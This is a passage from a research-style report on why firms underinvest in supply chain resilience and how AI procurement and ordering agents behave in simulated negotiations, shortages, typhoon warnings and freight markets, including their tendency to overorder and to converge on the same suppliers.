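Lacking a part can cost a carmaker far more than the part itself, which helps to explain this pattern. According to the same report, data centre operators will pay up to ten times the normal price for chips. If a car needs $50 worth of memory, matching that offer would add $450 to its cost, still much less than the $5,000 that the plant in the example loses on each car it can't build. Carmakers can therefore outbid other users for small quantities, if they ask in time and a supplier is willing to deal with them.

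Some carmakers have changed how they buy. General Motors set up a $4.5 billion facility in the summer of 2026 to pay for critical parts in advance, and both GM and Ford now have direct purchasing agreements with Micron. But most carmakers still lack large stocks and approved second suppliers. The report attributes this to high interest rates, which make stocks expensive, and to the time and money needed to approve another supplier.

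## Why do firms accept supply that fails?

Carmakers that still lack large stocks and second suppliers may have made a sensible choice. Protection costs money every year, and a firm can pay for decades before a disruption comes, so a shortage doesn't prove that the firm made a mistake. Showing that firms protect themselves too little requires evidence that they misjudge their own interest or that their interest differs from everyone else's.

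### When a shortage is the cheaper choice

In the earlier example of a car plant, 15 more days' stock of engines would cost $9 million a year and prevent an expected loss of $1.5 million a year. The plant should accept the risk. Society should accept it too, unless the plant's stoppages also cost other people at least $7.5 million a year on average.

Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, agree that preparing for every contingency would be wasteful. They compare firms with an imaginary planner who has the same technology and knows no more about the future, but wants the best result for society as a whole. Even this planner would not build enough capacity for every event, so the useful question is whether firms prepare less than the planner would.

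The claim that disruptions are rare is weaker for large firms. General Motors reports 856 direct suppliers, which have more than 18,000 suppliers of their own, according to figures cited in *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* (Grossman, Helpman and Sabal, 2023). If each direct supplier had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, General Motors should expect eight or nine failures annually. It could presumably absorb most of them, but not all. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) describes two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998, which led 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants to close. The strikes reduced the company's earnings by an estimated $2.83 billion.

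### Suppliers keep only part of the gain

In Capponi and colleagues' model, suppliers must build capacity before they know how much customers will want or what labour and energy will cost. Manufacturers can order parts in advance or buy them later at the spot price. Extra capacity makes it cheaper to meet high demand, and competition then lowers the spot price, so customers receive part of the saving.

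Suppose a new production line costs $100,000 a year and saves an average of $130,000 a year in overtime and rushed work. If $50,000 of the savings goes to customers through lower prices, the supplier keeps only $80,000, so it will not build the line, even though society would gain $30,000 a year from it.

The planner chooses capacity K so that:

αrK = (1 − α) E[wL]

Here r is the price of a unit of capacity, L is the amount of labour and other inputs that the supplier can adjust at short notice, and w is their price. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on these adjustable inputs, and E is the average over all possible conditions. Suppliers left to themselves follow a rule with one more term:

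αrK = (1 − α) E[wL] + E[(∂p/∂K) × Y]

Y is the quantity sold on the spot market, and ∂p/∂K is the change in the spot price when capacity grows by one unit. More capacity lowers the price, so the extra term is negative and suppliers build less than the planner would. The gap grows with the quantity they sell on the spot market.

Manufacturers could narrow the gap by ordering more in advance, but in the model they have little reason to. Suppliers expect good profits on the spot market, so they offer no discount for early orders, and manufacturers commit only to the lowest demand they might face. Carmakers' weak commitments to chipmakers before 2020 look similar. General Motors and Ford have since signed direct purchasing agreements with Micron, which are the kind of contract that would help.

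The result assumes that suppliers have some power over prices and that firms cannot sign a contract for every possible event. The gap shrinks if there are more suppliers, if their products are easier to substitute, or if they can expand output quickly. This may help explain why tablets run short less often than injectables. If contracts covered every event, a supplier could sell the benefit of its spare capacity in advance. But this would require insurance against a huge variety of risks, and Calvó López and Golub point out in *America's supply chains are a disaster waiting to happen* that markets for such insurance do not exist.

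All firms in the model are rational and look ahead, so the argument doesn't depend on short-sighted managers. Capponi and colleagues mention forces that work the other way. A supplier may hold spare capacity to deter new competitors, and powerful buyers may diversify or order early so that suppliers can't exploit them. In the main version of the model, customers can always get what they need at some price, so too little capacity only makes goods more expensive. Customers go without only in an extension with very large shocks. The model doesn't estimate how large the gap is in any real industry.

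### Protection in several tiers

Grossman and colleagues model a supply chain with any number of tiers, in which each firm can spend money to make its own failure less likely and to find more suppliers. (A revised version appeared in 2024 as *Optimal Resilience in Multitier Supply Chains*.) After disruptions, the surviving firms bargain over quantities and payments, so a supplier that stayed open must share the gain from doing so with its customer. If it gets half, it will spend at most 50 cents to create one dollar of joint gain. The customer's half is an externality, an effect on others that the decision maker ignores.

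A government could correct this by paying part of the cost of protection. For a firm in the middle of the chain, the best policy is:

firm's share of the cost = supplier's share of the gain ÷ buyer's share of the price

The buyer's share of the price is the part not covered by a purchase subsidy. The planner wants such subsidies because the markup added at each tier makes firms trade too little with one another. If supplier and buyer split the gain equally, then without a purchase subsidy the firm should pay 50 per cent of the cost of protection and the government the rest. If the government already pays 20 per cent of the purchase price, staying open becomes more profitable, and the firm should pay 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent.

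The formula can also produce a tax. A supplier that keeps 90 per cent of the gain and benefits from the same purchase subsidy would otherwise spend too much on protection, so it should pay 112.5 per cent of the cost. The theory therefore does not imply that every firm spends too little on protection.

If subsidising purchases between companies is politically impossible, the best subsidy for protection is larger further up the chain, as long as buyers' bargaining power does not increase towards the consumer. Markups in later tiers reduce demand for early inputs, so the makers of those inputs earn less from staying open. A government with a limited budget would have more reason to support the makers of basic components than the companies that assemble the final product.

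The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions that firms bargain after the disruption and that buyers cannot judge a supplier's protection before choosing it. Penalties for failing to deliver, or visible differences in reliability, would give suppliers a stronger reason to invest in protection. Galdin's simulation for injectable drugs, in which penalties worked best, supports this. Grossman and colleagues expect some of the problem to remain even with better contracts, because a complete solution might need payments that depend on decisions throughout the network. Their model also assumes that firms fail independently, so it leaves out floods, lockdowns and other shocks that hit many firms at once.

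### How a diversified network can collapse

Elliott and colleagues show that a shock that makes every supply relationship a little less reliable can stop a whole network of firms from working, even if each firm has two suppliers for every input. Port congestion, tighter credit or a backlog in the courts that enforce contracts could all make relationships less reliable in this way.

In their model, each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Every relationship works with probability x. If r is the probability that a firm can produce, then in a very deep network:

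r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

A supplier delivers only if it can produce and the relationship works. Both hold with probability xr. The term (1 − xr)ⁿ is the chance that all n suppliers of one input fail to deliver, so the right-hand side is the chance that the firm gets at least one delivery of every input. The table applies this to firms that need two inputs and have two suppliers for each. In the ten-tier column, the firms at the top of the chain never fail.

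| Chance that a relationship works | Firms able to produce, ten tiers | Firms able to produce, very deep network | Firms able to produce, inputs from spot markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% | 96% |
| 84% | 83% | 0% | 95% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% | 92% |
| 75% | under 0.1% | 0% | 88% |

In a very deep network, production collapses when the reliability of relationships falls below about 84.4 per cent. Elliott and colleagues call this threshold a precipice. With ten tiers the fall is less abrupt, and a drop in reliability from 85 to 84 per cent reduces output by only about four percentage points. But a drop from 85 to 75 per cent stops almost all production.

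A planner would never leave the network at the edge, because spending a little more on relationships there brings a very large gain. Individual firms can still end up there, because each pays for its own relationships but ignores the benefit to firms further down the chain. A firm with reliable suppliers can also save money by investing less itself. For a range of costs and profits, these choices leave the network almost exactly at the edge. Firms may make the same choices even when they know a shock could come. All firms might prefer a joint commitment to spend more, but each gains by leaving the spending to others.

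More suppliers would help if nothing else changed. With three per input instead of two, the edge falls from about 84 to 65 per cent. However, firms may respond by spending less on each relationship, and the main result holds for any number of suppliers from two up. A rule that only requires more suppliers could therefore leave the network as fragile as before.

The sudden collapse requires long chains of firms that each need several inputs from particular suppliers. Reliability declines smoothly if firms can buy from any working supplier on a spot market, as the last column shows, or if only one input is at risk. Carmakers, which must test and approve each new chip supplier, fit the assumptions much better than a food company that buys cardboard boxes.

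Elliott and colleagues' model is compatible with Capponi and colleagues' argument that relying on spot markets makes suppliers build too little capacity. Elliott and colleagues ask whether a firm can find another supplier after a disruption, while Capponi and colleagues ask who pays for capacity beforehand. A buyer can benefit from access to a spot market and still do harm by planning to buy everything there.

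Firms need time to change their supply relationships, which Elliott and colleagues put at several quarters, and the network may recover after that. They show that fragility can arise from sensible choices, but they do not measure whether any real network is near the point where a small shock would cause collapse. The closures at General Motors are weaker evidence than such a measurement would be, because they show only that failures spread.

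### When every firm picks the same location

*Uncertainty of Supply Chains* (Kancs, 2024) describes a simpler mechanism. Kancs, a researcher at the European Commission, simulated manufacturers that can buy inputs from two locations, South and East. A shock may remove a location's entire workforce for one period, and firms must choose their suppliers before they know whether one will occur. South is less likely to suffer a shock, so every firm buys there, and the whole chain stops when a shock does hit South.

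The firms in this simulation crowd into the safer location. According to Kancs, the outcome is essentially the same if South is cheaper rather than safer. That version is closer to buying on price. Calvó López and Golub explain why many buyers would find the same place cheapest. Suppliers that cluster together share skilled workers and know-how, and a buyer saves on transport and coordination by using several of them.

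A planner in the simulation buys from both locations. A planner who knows how likely shocks are may buy more from South, while one who doesn't know and prepares for the worst buys half from each. Either way, some production survives a shock in South. Splitting purchases makes production less efficient in every normal period, so the planner's choice is better only if society values continued supply more than the lost efficiency.

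The simulation exaggerates firms' tendency to buy from a single location. In it, South can apparently serve every buyer, and no firm considers how its choice affects the survival of the chain. In practice, a manufacturer that bought from East would be the only one still producing after a shock in South, and could charge very high prices. That prospect should persuade some firms to choose East, unless contracts, price controls or fear of public anger would stop them from raising prices. Limited capacity or rising wages in South would also lead some firms to buy elsewhere. Without such forces, firms with the same information and reasoning will make the same choice.

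### Incentives inside the firm

These economists treat each firm as a single decision maker that knows its own interest. In a real company, the person who chooses a supplier may not bear the cost when that supplier fails. In the car plant example, the $3,000 a year for extra chip stocks may come out of the purchasing budget, while the much larger loss from a stoppage falls on the factory and the sales department.

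The problem is worse because managers often leave before a supplier fails. If the chip supplier has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, a purchasing manager who stays for five years has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing a failure. About nine in ten managers who refuse to pay for the stock will seem to have saved money with no downside. A company that promotes people on annual savings would reward them.

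There is only indirect evidence of how common such incentives are. Sellers of sourcing software and reverse auctions measured their success in savings, but this does not show how companies set their buyers' pay or promotions, or whether companies that reward savings have more shortages.

Buyers also cannot protect themselves against dependencies they don't know about. Toyota, which has more resources than most companies, tried to map its supply network after the 2011 earthquake. Elliott and colleagues report that the map reached the tenth tier and included 400,000 items, but that Toyota never finished it.

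A single company may not profit from finding weak suppliers and getting them to improve, since much of the benefit goes to others. Dell and Lenovo share 2,272 suppliers, according to figures cited by Grossman and colleagues. If Dell found a weak plant among them and persuaded it to improve, Lenovo would benefit without paying.

Unlike externalities, poor incentives inside a firm lose money for its owners, who can correct them. A company could charge the cost of stoppages to the purchasing budget, or judge its buyers on deliveries as well as prices. Toyota's concessions to suppliers that held more chips suggest that its managers looked beyond the purchase price. Owners have no similar reason to correct a decision that profits them but harms their customers or other firms.

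### What this means for sourcing software

Suppose a buyer's only supplier has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost the buyer $3 million and other people $5 million. A second supplier would prevent all of this harm but cost the buyer $86,000 more a year. The buyer's expected loss from a failure is $60,000 a year, so it is better off with one supplier. The total expected loss, including other people's, is $160,000 a year, so society would be better off if the buyer had two.

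An algorithm that minimises its owner's expected cost will choose one supplier, even with perfect data on every price and risk. The software is doing what its owner wants, so this is a different problem from an objective that leaves out something the owner cares about. Adding shortage risk to the award calculation can correct the mistakes that firms make at their own expense. But the $5 million cost to other people will affect the award only if a contract, a penalty or a public rule makes the buyer pay some of it.

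None of the four models includes software, so they cannot show whether it makes supply more or less fragile, but they suggest how it could do either. Software that helps buyers compare suppliers' reliability before choosing would give suppliers more reason to invest in reliability. Software that makes it easy to switch suppliers and buy at the current price could lead buyers to order less in advance, and suppliers would then build less capacity.

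Better information about risk may also change little on its own. In one version of Kancs's simulation, firms know the probability of a shock in each location and still all buy from South.

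## What do AI procurement tools do, and how do they act when supply is short?

AI procurement tools range from programs that compare bids to agents that negotiate or place orders themselves. Most published accounts of their use report time or money saved in normal conditions. The best evidence on how they act during a shortage comes from simulations.

### What companies use them for

Xometry Europe, a manufacturing marketplace, uses AI to find a suitable supplier for each order. Its models use past performance, technical difficulty and other circumstances to predict how likely an order is to go wrong, so the tool optimises at least partly for reliability. The company's director of sourcing, quoted in AI Magazine (2026), says this approach "significantly improves execution reliability" but gives no figure.

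The shipping company Maersk uses software from Keelvar to run tenders and score bids. According to the same magazine, the aim is to get the best value by balancing cost with sustainability. Maersk measures success mainly by speed. It completed 200 tenders in the first month, and work that used to take weeks now takes days or hours. Like the savings CombineNet reported, these figures don't show how well the chosen suppliers later delivered.

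*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), citing Pactum's own website, reports that Walmart uses Pactum's negotiating agents for "tail-spend" contracts with thousands of suppliers. Tail spend is the large number of small purchases that a company cannot practically negotiate one by one. Such an agent normally seeks better prices and terms for its owner. But a small contract can still carry a large risk, because the lack of a one-dollar chip can stop a car plant.

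Other agents order stock. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with a large, unnamed supermarket chain. The agents forecast sales, monitor stocks and draft orders to suppliers, and a manager must approve each order. The aim is to match stock to each shop's demand with less manual work, and the researchers report improvements in both. Several of them work for consultancies or technology firms.

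The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and purchasing managers in 2026 and found that most companies were testing or already using AI agents to buy technology. BCG advises companies on such projects, and buying software licences differs from buying medicines or car parts. A clear majority of companies kept a person in control, and 71 per cent of respondents named trust in autonomous decisions as an organisational barrier. Managers reported large gains in internal efficiency more often than in their dealings with suppliers.

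### How negotiating agents divide the profit

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models to see how they would divide the profit from a deal. One model played a buyer that resells a product for $60 a unit, and another played a seller that makes it for $30. They bargained over the quantity and the total payment. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and earned nothing if they failed to agree.

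The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main tests, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. The buyer's share of the profit depended heavily on the provider, ranging from 37.9 to 41.9 per cent for OpenAI's models, from 44.3 to 53.9 per cent for Google's Gemini models, and from 52.7 to 91.4 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models.

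Liang and Xu also paired the strongest models of the three providers with one another. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit.

| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max captured 91 per cent of the profit when it bought from another Qwen3-Max, but only about 60 per cent when it bought from the other two models. The highest figure is therefore due in large part to Qwen's weakness as a seller. A supplier could partly protect itself by choosing a different model.

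The difference could affect whether a supplier survives. If demand averages 80 units, the best possible deal creates a joint profit of about $2,160 on goods that cost $2,400 to make. A seller that keeps 9 per cent of that profit earns about $190, or 8 per cent of its production cost. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, it would keep 62 per cent, or about $1,340. The seller has to pay for its buildings, quality inspectors and any spare capacity out of its share.

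A supplier squeezed like this for years might cut its spare capacity or leave the market, as some drug makers did after losing tenders. The experiment covers only single deals, so it cannot show whether that would happen. The seller in it also had no other customers, and a real supplier with other customers could reject a bad offer.

The buyer can also influence the result through its instructions to the agent. In the experiment, these included how fast a deal lost value with each round of bargaining. Buyers captured 70.9 per cent of the profit when delay cost them little and the seller a lot, but only 40.2 per cent in the opposite case. These settings explained about 14 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, while the type of demand, the strength of the model and who made the first offer together explained less than 2 per cent. A company can make its agent act patiently at no cost,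 even if the company is in a hurry.

Weaker models sometimes accepted deals that lost money. This happened in 19.2 per cent of negotiations with the weakest model from each provider, 0.6 per cent with the middle models, and never with the strongest. The buyer was usually the side that lost money. A simple automatic check of expected profit would catch such deals, but it would not stop a strong agent from pushing a supplier's profit close to zero.

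### The beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain, and every week each player decides how much to order from the next stage up. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they cannot yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive.

A small rise in customer demand tends to cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. One cause can be seen in the beer game, a supply chain simulation, where a player who runs short often forgets the beer already on its way and orders it again.

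In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced the four players with language models. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model with identical customer demand, which rose once, from 4 to 8 units a week. In the table, "variation" is the standard deviation of the total cost as a share of its average. The last row shows Qwen-3 4B after further training on simulated supply chains.

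| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without extra training or rules, GPT-5 mini's agents had average costs 33 per cent lower than those of student teams, and Qwen-3 4B's had average costs 77 per cent lower. But a company goes through each shortage only once, and its result could be as bad as the worst run. The retailer's orders differed little between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. Orders varied widely even when customer demand stayed at 4 units throughout.

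Asking the model 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly a poor strategy that the model repeats every time, such as ignoring goods on the way, rather than random noise.

A simple spending cap helped much more. Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, which prevented huge panic orders. Average costs fell by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3 per cent in one place and 22 per cent in another. The cap also halved Qwen's variation and cut its highest cost by 45 per cent.

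However, Long and colleagues could choose a suitable cap because they knew what demand would be. A hospital that had capped its mask orders at twice normal demand in early 2020 could not have bought what it needed. A person should therefore be able to lift any such limit quickly.

Training the model to reduce the cost of the whole chain worked best. When each of the four agents learned only from its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a simulated case of the "local optimization" that Emiliani and Stec criticised. Training on whole-chain costs is hard to apply in practice because separate companies rarely share their costs.

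The game tests a jump in demand, not the failure of a supplier, and the models were small or already dated in 2026.

### Warnings of a typhoon

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) tested newer models on a disruption that might not happen. Its version of the beer game has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the last two. Customers buy four units a day on average.

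On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50 per cent chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises this to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30. The port then either stays open or closes for three days from day 17. Goods take four days to arrive, so only orders the importer places on day 11 or 12 can arrive before the port closes.

Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a formula that keeps each company's stock at a fixed target. After a warning, the importer raises its target by:

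extra stock = k × p × 3 days × 4 units a day

Here p is the probability that the port will close, and k sets how strongly the importer reacts. If k is 1, a warning with a 50 per cent chance of closure adds 6 units, which is the expected loss of supply. The best setting tested was k = 0.5, which adds only 3 units for the same warning. Over 1,000 simulated series of customer demand, this setting lowered the chain's average cost by only about 1 per cent.

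The agents mostly reacted more strongly. For the case where the update raised the risk, the table compares the agents' extra orders with the formula's at k = 1. It also shows how much the warnings changed each chain's average cost, including cases where the port stayed open.

| Model running all four companies | Extra orders relative to the formula | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | +3% |
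| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | +4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | +7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | +16% |

The increases for the two Claude models are statistically clear, but those for the two GPT models could be due to chance. On average, the warnings did not save any of the four chains money, even when the port closed.

One reason is that retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port does not supply them directly. In the chain run by Sonnet, the wholesaler's orders drained the stock of the importer, the only company cut off from its supplier. The importer's backlog of unfilled orders tripled when the port closed after the update had raised the risk. The Sonnet agents also took little account of goods already on the way, and kept placing extra orders during the closure, when nothing could arrive.

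In normal weather, orders from all four models varied less than customer demand at every stage, so there was no bullwhip effect. The problem appeared mainly when the agents received an alarming message. A buyer that tests an agent only in ordinary weeks could easily miss it.

The study used ten series of customer demand, one wording of the instructions and a low setting for how much the models reason before answering. More reasoning might reduce the overreaction. The formula had an advantage because Joo and colleagues had tuned its normal stock targets on 400 other demand series. People also hoard, but the study did not test them under the same warnings.

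Drug shortages may provoke a similar reaction. *ShortageSim* (2025) simulates a drug supply chain in which language models respond to FDA announcements. According to Joo and colleagues, alerts sent before a shortage was certain more than doubled the simulated buyers' stockpiling, while total supply hardly changed. If real purchasing agents behaved like this, a public alert meant to protect patients could leave hospitals that order late without the drug.

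### Can AI detect disruptions earlier?

AI can also help when buyers do not know who supplies their suppliers, which was often a problem in the earlier shortages. *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) cites research finding that more than a third of disruptions begin beyond a buyer's direct suppliers. The paper's system reads news reports, matches the companies and places in them to a map of a buyer's suppliers, calculates which direct suppliers are exposed, and suggests alternatives.

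AlMahri and colleagues tested the tool on 30 invented scenarios involving three carmakers. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of its answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers that it found, were between 0.962 and 0.991 out of 1. An analysis took just under four minutes and cost about 8 cents. They compare that time with the several days that human analysts typically need, but that figure comes from industry benchmarks, not from analysts working on the same scenarios.

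The system also starts with a map of the supply network, which few buyers have. Even Toyota never finished its own. Language models can now do some of this mapping. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) used archived company websites to map links between semiconductor firms. More than 88 per cent of the links it reported were correct, and it found more than 70 per cent of the links it should have found. An earlier language-model method found fewer than 20 per cent.

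That is a large improvement, but to discover that two of its suppliers depend on the same plant, a buyer must find both suppliers' links to it. If the buyer has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding each link, it will find both only 49 per cent of the time. Companies also leave some links off their websites, and drug makers keep even the location of their plants secret, so a map that shows no shared plant is weak evidence that there is none.

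*Helicase* (2026) describes newer systems that search the web for missing links instead of working through a fixed set of documents. This may fill some of the gaps, though not where the information is secret.

News-based monitoring also fails if nobody reports the disruption. In *Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions*, Hao, Long and colleagues (2026) propose using changes in companies' stock levels instead. Each company turns its stock records into a short statistical summary and shares only that with others in the same tier. If several companies' stock levels suddenly start to move similarly, they may have the same problem further up the chain, which the system then traces tier by tier.

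In simulations of four-tier supply chains, this method located broken supply links better than watching for a company's own stock to fall below a threshold. It worked less well when companies bought from several tiers at once, as many real companies do. It also requires competitors to cooperate, even if they share only summaries.

These studies make it plausible that AI will find some disruptions and hidden dependencies sooner than people do. None of them measures how much earlier a real company received a warning, or whether the warning prevented a shortage. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reviews this research for chip firms, adds that a company that detects a disruption does not yet know how badly it will be affected.

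### Noticing a problem and responding well

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) measured the detection of problems separately from the response to them. Four language models each managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks, in 50 scenarios. Problems could develop in demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality or a canal on the shipping route. The models received only indirect signs of these problems, such as longer waits at the port. Each week they had to write an assessment of what was happening and then place an order.

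All four models identified between 84 and 88 per cent of the problems, usually within a week. Their costs differed much more. Deb and Krishnan scored them as follows:

score = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

The simple rule keeps stock at a fixed target regardless of any signs of trouble. The reference is a program that receives the same signs as the agent, calculates the probability of each problem and chooses the cheapest response. In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Sonnet saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so Sonnet's score was 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26.

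The average scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Grok and DeepSeek detected problems slightly faster than the other two, but they would have scored higher on average if they had ignored all the signs and followed the simple rule.

The agents sometimes reacted too little to a disruption and sometimes too much. In the scenario above, Sonnet correctly recognised that the port was congested, but it counted 104 units stuck in transit as if they would soon arrive, ordered nothing, and had no stock for weeks. In another scenario, DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight, fixed freight rates and large extra orders, which it was still paying for after the canal had reopened.

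Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once per scenario. The reference program also had an unfair advantage because it used the true probabilities that problems would start and end. But the simple rule had no information about current problems, and it still beat two models that had usually diagnosed them correctly.

This suggests that a language model could read the news and estimate the probability of a disruption, while a tested formula could set the order quantity. AlMahri and colleagues already leave risk calculations to fixed programs and let a manager approve the recommendations. None of these studies tests the full combination, and a formula tuned for one product may fail for another.

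An early warning also has little value if the buyer has nowhere else to order. A carmaker may learn of a fire at a chip plant within four minutes and still need months to approve another supplier.

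## Do AI buying agents send business to fewer suppliers?

A buyer can act on a warning of disruption only if another supplier has goods to spare, which depends on where other buyers have placed their orders. If many companies let similar AI agents choose their suppliers, the agents may all choose the same one. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so that their choices and errors coincide.

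### Why shared choices matter

Suppose 100 buyers of equal size each buy everything from one of 20 suppliers. Each buyer's own HHI is then 10,000. If the buyers choose independently, each supplier serves about five of them, and the HHI of the whole market is about 600. When one supplier fails, the other 19 can serve its customers by raising their output by about 5 per cent.

Now suppose that all 100 buyers use agents that prefer the same supplier. Each buyer's HHI is still 10,000, but the market's HHI is now 10,000 too. If that supplier fails, every buyer is cut off, and the other suppliers have had no orders to keep their plants open. Requiring every buyer to have two suppliers would help less than it seems to. If all the agents choose the same two, each buyer's HHI falls to 5,000, but the market depends on two suppliers instead of 20. A buyer that looks only at its own purchases cannot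 tell whether other buyers depend on the same suppliers.

In Kancs's simulation, firms crowded into one location because they all had the same information about risk. Agents built on the same model could also share preferences and errors, so they might choose the same suppliers even when there is no good reason to favour them.

Language models tend to agree with copies of themselves. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, any valid answer earned the reward. In the others, subjects had to match another subject of the same kind, or differ from one. Every model matched its own copy more often than people matched each other, even when matching earned nothing.

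When rewarded for matching, copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When rewarded for differing, copies agreed 27 per cent of the time and people 4 per cent. Choosing at random among 25 equally likely answers would produce 4 per cent agreement, while 27 per cent corresponds to choosing among fewer than four. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick an obscure answer, but evidently copies often picked the same one.

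Pairing different models and using a setting that makes answers more random each reduced agreement, but people were still better at giving different answers. This could matter in a shortage, when a buyer does best by contacting a supplier that others have overlooked. However, naming a city involves no prices, stocks or past dealings, which could all lead real buyers' agents to different suppliers.

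Agents that choose business partners also seem consistent. In *SCSimulator* (2026), a simulation of the paper products sector, GPT-4o's decisions were highly consistent in 91 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 85 per cent. But the simulated networks matched the real ones only moderately, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

The most direct test of whether AI buying agents choose the same suppliers comes from road freight, where the software company project44 announced an AI procurement agent in February 2026. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 shippers (companies with goods to send) hire 20 carriers over 30 days. The agents ran on three small models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

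Each shipper has one load to send every day. Its agent sees a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialties, and ranks three of them. The platform offers the load to the first choice, then to the second and third if the earlier ones are full. If all three are full, the load stays behind and the shipper bears a cost for the delay. Ten shippers put cost first, ten put reliability first, and the rest have other priorities.

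Carriers change their prices daily by this rule, within an upper and a lower limit:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (tons requested ÷ capacity − 1)]

A carrier that receives requests for three times its capacity raises its price by 20 per cent the next day.

On the first day in one simulated market, up to 38 of the 50 shippers (76 per cent) made the same carrier their first choice. That carrier was the most popular whichever company's AI model the shippers used. In other markets, a different carrier was the favourite, with between 14 and 37 first choices. A carrier could handle only about two to four average loads a day, so most of these requests had to go to other carriers.

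The favourite in that market was also a sensible choice, because it was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers with a track record. The agents therefore agreed at least partly because they assessed the same facts in the same way, which can explain the result without a shared quirk.

Ezaki and colleagues measure concentration as the share of shippers' first choices that go to the three most requested carriers (κ), giving recent days more weight. This share averaged 0.79 on the first day and fell to a little over 0.4, while random choice would give 0.18. Full carriers turned loads away, so shippers' second and third choices got work, and the most requested carrier's prices rose to the upper limit within 13 days. When they slowed the price changes, that carrier lost its lead more slowly but ended with about the same share. The capacity limits therefore caused most of the spread of requests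 across carriers, and prices mainly affected how fast it happened.

The adjustment helped newcomers. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, served 81 loads in the month and ended with a rating of 0.84. The adjustment also raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of distance and weight, and halved the shippers' surplus (the value of the service minus what they paid).

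The table shows κ at the end of the month under different conditions.

| Shippers' model and what they see | Share of first choices held by the top three carriers (κ) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.18 |
| GPT, lists of 3 to 10 carriers | 0.26 to 0.31 |
| GPT, all 20 carriers | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Gemini, all 20 carriers | 0.51 |
| Claude, lists of any length | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| Mix of all three models, all 20 carriers | 0.41 |
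| GPT, all 20 carriers and their free capacity | 0.29 |

Longer lists raised GPT's average κ from 0.26 to 0.43, mostly once the lists had more than ten carriers. Part of the rise occurred because longer lists show the favourite to more shippers. The platform draws a new random selection of carriers for every load, so with lists of three, only about 15 per cent of shippers see the favourite on any given day. When the favourite was on the list, the chance that an agent chose it fell from 57 per cent with three carriers to 14 per cent with 20.

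Showing each carrier's free capacity worked best. It reduced κ by about a third and more than doubled the shippers' surplus, from 0.19 to 0.41, mainly because almost no loads were left unshipped. The HHI of first-day requests was about 1,100 instead of 3,100, so shippers hardly crowded onto the same carriers. Neither displaying carriers' true reliability instead of their customer ratings nor fixing the order of the list made a detectable difference.

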